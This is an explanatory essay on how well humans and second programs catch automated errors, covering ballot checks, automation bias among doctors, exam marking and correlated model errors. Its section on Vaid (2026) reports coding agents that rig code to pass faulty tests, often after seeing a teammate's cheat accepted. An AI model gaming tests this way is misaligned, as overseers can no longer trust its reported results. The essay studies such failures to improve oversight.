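Georgia's audits cannot show whether the touchscreens printed the right names, so the state relies on voters to read the printout before they put it into the scanner. Offices that automate their paperwork often add a similar safeguard by having a person approve each result. These checks answer an objection to the trust argument, because somebody should notice if the machine goes wrong. Researchers have tested how often voters notice errors on their printouts.

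### Voters and their printouts

Halderman's team ran its mock election in 2019 in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues describe it in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020). The team told 241 participants that they would be trying out a new type of voting machine, and gave them a shortened copy of the city's real 2018 ballot. The machines changed one contest on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and poll workers recorded who complained.

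| What the voters got | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder on arrival | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| At the scanner, a statement that the paper is the official vote | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner, a question whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the statement | 13 | 100% | 39% |
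| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The timing of prompts mattered a good deal. The sign and the reminder on arrival made no measurable difference to reporting, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. Reporting rose when a poll worker spoke to voters after the ballot had printed. The strongest result, in the last row, comes from only 21 people, who were given a random mix of unfamiliar names. People copying a list have a reason to check their work and something to check it against, while most real voters rely on memory.

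Five participants noticed a discrepancy but thought they might have caused it themselves. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that poll workers prompt every voter at the scanner and that officials track complaints, but still consider hand-marked ballots safer.

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, distinguished voters who don't check their ballots from voters who check but miss a change. The researchers gave altered ballot printouts to 108 people in Houston. Only 25 examined the paper, but 19 of those 25 found a change. Written and spoken reminders raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. When Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required people to check, participants made only 4 errors in 1,440 contests. So people can check ballots almost perfectly when they are required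 to and have a list to compare with.

Few voters in real elections look at their printed ballots for long. Observers in Georgia watched more than 4,000 voters at 39 polling places on election day in 2020, in a study that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained from the state. A fifth didn't check the printout, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for one to five seconds, and 19% for longer. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the study proved that voters review their ballots, while critics said it showed that half of them don't. Nobody altered a ballot, so the study could not measure whether the people who looked would have caught an error. In the Ann Arbor experiment, participants who noticed an error took about two minutes on average between printing and submitting, against 43 seconds for the others.

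Voters' own accounts are a poor guide to how often they check their printouts. In a survey by CEIR, an election research group, 90% of Georgians who had used the touchscreens said they had double-checked the printout. An election office that relied on the survey would think this safeguard was nearly complete.

Evidence from elsewhere is similar. During a 2018 primary in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, about half of voters reviewed their printouts. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* adds that when researchers showed people an unmarked copy of their ballot immediately afterwards, most did not notice that contests were wrong or missing. *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*, a 2024 report for NIST by Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues, also found no strong habit of checking.

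### When the checker believes the machine

Voters are amateurs who check a ballot every year or two. An official whose job is to approve results will usually at least look at them, but may then accept an answer because a machine gave it. Psychologists call this automation bias and first described it in aviation.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

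That gap includes both the help from a good suggestion and the harm from a bad one, so it overstates the harm. The AI was also imaginary, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 30% of cases. Even so, experience clearly gave only partial protection.

Training also gives only partial protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to judge AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Every doctor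 had access to AI advice, so the trial does not show whether they would have done better without it.

People sometimes catch the system's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than people working unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help. On that evidence, a clerk who can see the number 140 on a school's form is much better placed to catch a mistake than an official who must approve a bid's score of 7.4.

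Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong on three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, which averaged the ratings of three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic lights helped because the other models often detected errors, so they would help less with a mistake that all the models make.

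### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws nevertheless treat a human approver as a safeguard in itself. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and objected to them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

Policies that require people to oversee AI systems face two objections. The first is the evidence that people are bad at this job. The second is political, and it would matter even if people were somewhat better at oversight. An oversight rule can make a flawed system easier to adopt, because a ministry can satisfy the rule by pointing to the official who reviews every case. When the system fails, that official takes the blame instead of the ministry or the vendor, despite not having chosen the system and perhaps not having had time to examine its output.

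Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works in tests. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it.

Some lawyers reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, such as treating the people affected with dignity or making sure somebody is accountable. A parent may want a person to consider a school appeal even if the person is no more accurate than the software. Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human without saying what the human is for, and they want the law to state the purpose.

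One could also argue that weak oversight is better than none. Even when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated nearly half of the mammograms correctly, and a ministry that removed its approvers would lose whatever they catch. This argument does not answer Green's second objection, because he is often comparing a flawed system that has an approver with no system at all. It is stronger for a ministry that would automate anyway.

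Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes part of the way towards Green's position. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. But awareness did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from that bias, and the article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

### Marking exams

England bans marking exams by AI alone because of a rule that marks need a human judgement, according to Ofqual's January blog post *Using AI in marking* (2026). Ofqual also worries about accuracy, bias and students' right to challenge a mark that nobody can explain. Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* that even a technically perfect marking system would fail if people did not understand it or know who was responsible for its mistakes.

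Requiring a human decision doesn't ensure that anyone checks the AI's work carefully. An examiner who reads an essay closely and one who glances at the AI's mark and clicks "accept" have both made a decision of some kind. Jisc, the British body that supports technology in colleges and universities, ran into this problem in a year-long pilot that began in 2025. Institutions could try specialised marking tools or general ones such as ChatGPT, but a person had to oversee the marking.

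Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that the AI's feedback could steer educators' own judgement, and that some checks risked shrinking to a quick look. The institutions were using AI to save work, but a marker who carefully reads both the essay and the feedback saves little. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) concludes that the tools may not save academics any time in the long run. Tom Moule of Jisc suggested that the gain might instead be richer feedback for the same effort.

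These findings come from discussions, feedback forms and interviews, so they do not show how many incorrect marks the markers missed. But the incentive Jisc describes would exist in any office that automates to cut costs.

The pilot's best remedy was to have educators read the student's work and make notes before they saw the AI's feedback, so they had their own view to compare with it. Ofqual similarly sees promise in using AI to check the quality of human marking and to train markers. If an examiner marks first and software then flags unusual marks for a second look, the software cannot bias the first judgement.

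A person approving one script at a time would also miss some faults. Bauckham cites a study in which a scoring algorithm appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. A pattern like that shows only when someone compares many marks, ideally with marks from examiners who never saw the algorithm's.

Pressure to relax the rule is growing. Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026 and now lists AI-driven innovation and growth among its aims, but kept its basic approach. The e-Assessment Association, an industry body, welcomed the update and said the question was no longer whether AI has a place in assessment.

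### Can a second program do the checking?

Machines don't get bored, so an office might have a second program read every form and send a person only the forms on which the two programs disagree. How well this works depends on whether the programs make different mistakes.

Suppose two programs each misread 1% of a million forms. If their errors are independent, both misread 1% of 1%, or 100 forms. If the second program shares half of the first one's errors, both misread 5,000 forms, 50 times as many. Some of these errors would still be noticed, because the programs can misread the same form as different numbers. But when both read the same wrong number, nobody will look at the form.

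A general formula shows how sensitive this is. If each program has an error rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the share of forms that both misread is

> *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If two programs each have a 1% error rate and their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, both will be wrong on the same case about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as if their errors were independent. The more accurate the programs are, the larger the factor by which the same correlation increases their shared errors.

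Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million test inputs.

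The programs were good, failing on about 0.07% of inputs on average. But on 1,255 inputs at least two of them failed together, roughly ten times the number expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and students made equivalent mistakes on them without copying each other. Most failures still affected only one version, so a second program would have caught many of them, but far fewer than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

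Another reason language models may agree is that they often learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not translate directly into the shared half in the example above.

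A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. A ministry that bought models from two companies for safety could therefore get little more protection than it would from one.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. On average, two models both accepted about 13% of the false statements. They then trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. This cut the figure to 9%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate; their mistakes overlapped just as much. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between these readings from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false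 statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models carried about as much independent information as two votes.

One proposed check needs no answer key. An office can ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check cannot distinguish two models whose answers are consistent but wrong from two models that are right.

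None of these studies involved reading handwritten numbers. A ministry would have to run both programs on its own forms, compare the results with correct figures supplied by people, and count how often both programs are wrong at once. Vision-language models and older OCR programs tend to make different kinds of mistakes, so pairing one of each would probably catch more errors than pairing two vision-language models.

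### When one program learns from another's cheating

A second AI can go wrong in another way if it sees what the first one did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied AI agents that write code in teams. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit honest work and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code rigged to pass.

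In the main series, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% did. Fewer agents cheated if the record marked the teammate's cheat as rejected, but some still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. The record had shown them a method that worked, even when it marked the cheat as rejected.

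Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but the number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after a second. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, though, most agents ignored a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may be very different for programs that score bids or read forms. The risk still suggests that a program checking another should work from the original document, without access to the first program's answer or a record of which answers passed before. Jisc's educators needed a similar arrangement.

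### Approve everything, or re-read a few?

An office with limited staff can ask them to approve every figure, or to read a random sample of forms without seeing the model's answers.

| | Approving every case | Re-reading a random sample blind |
|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Can stop a wrong payment to a single school before it happens | Measures how often the final figures are wrong |
| Main weakness | The approver sees the model's answer first and may simply accept it | Will usually miss a change to one or two forms |
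| What it needs | The original form on screen, time to read it, and power to correct the figure | The original forms, a sample nobody can predict, and power to order a wider check |

Offices often fail to give approvers what they need to do the job. Indonesia's polling officials, for example, could flag Sirekap's errors but not correct them. Approvers may also see so few mistakes that they stop expecting any. An office can counter this by adding forms with deliberate errors and counting how many the approvers catch, as long as it removes those forms before any money moves. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray pictures.

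If reading a form takes 20 seconds, one person needs about 28 hours to approve 5,000 of them properly, so an approver who finishes in an afternoon is probably not reading them all. Two people who each read 300 forms blind need a little over three hours in total.

The two methods work well together if the sample comes after the approval. Suppose the model misreads 50 of the 5,000 forms and the approvers catch only 10 of them. A blind sample of 300 then has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the remaining 40. If the sample turns up an error, the ministry learns that its approvers are missing some, which it could not learn from their signatures.
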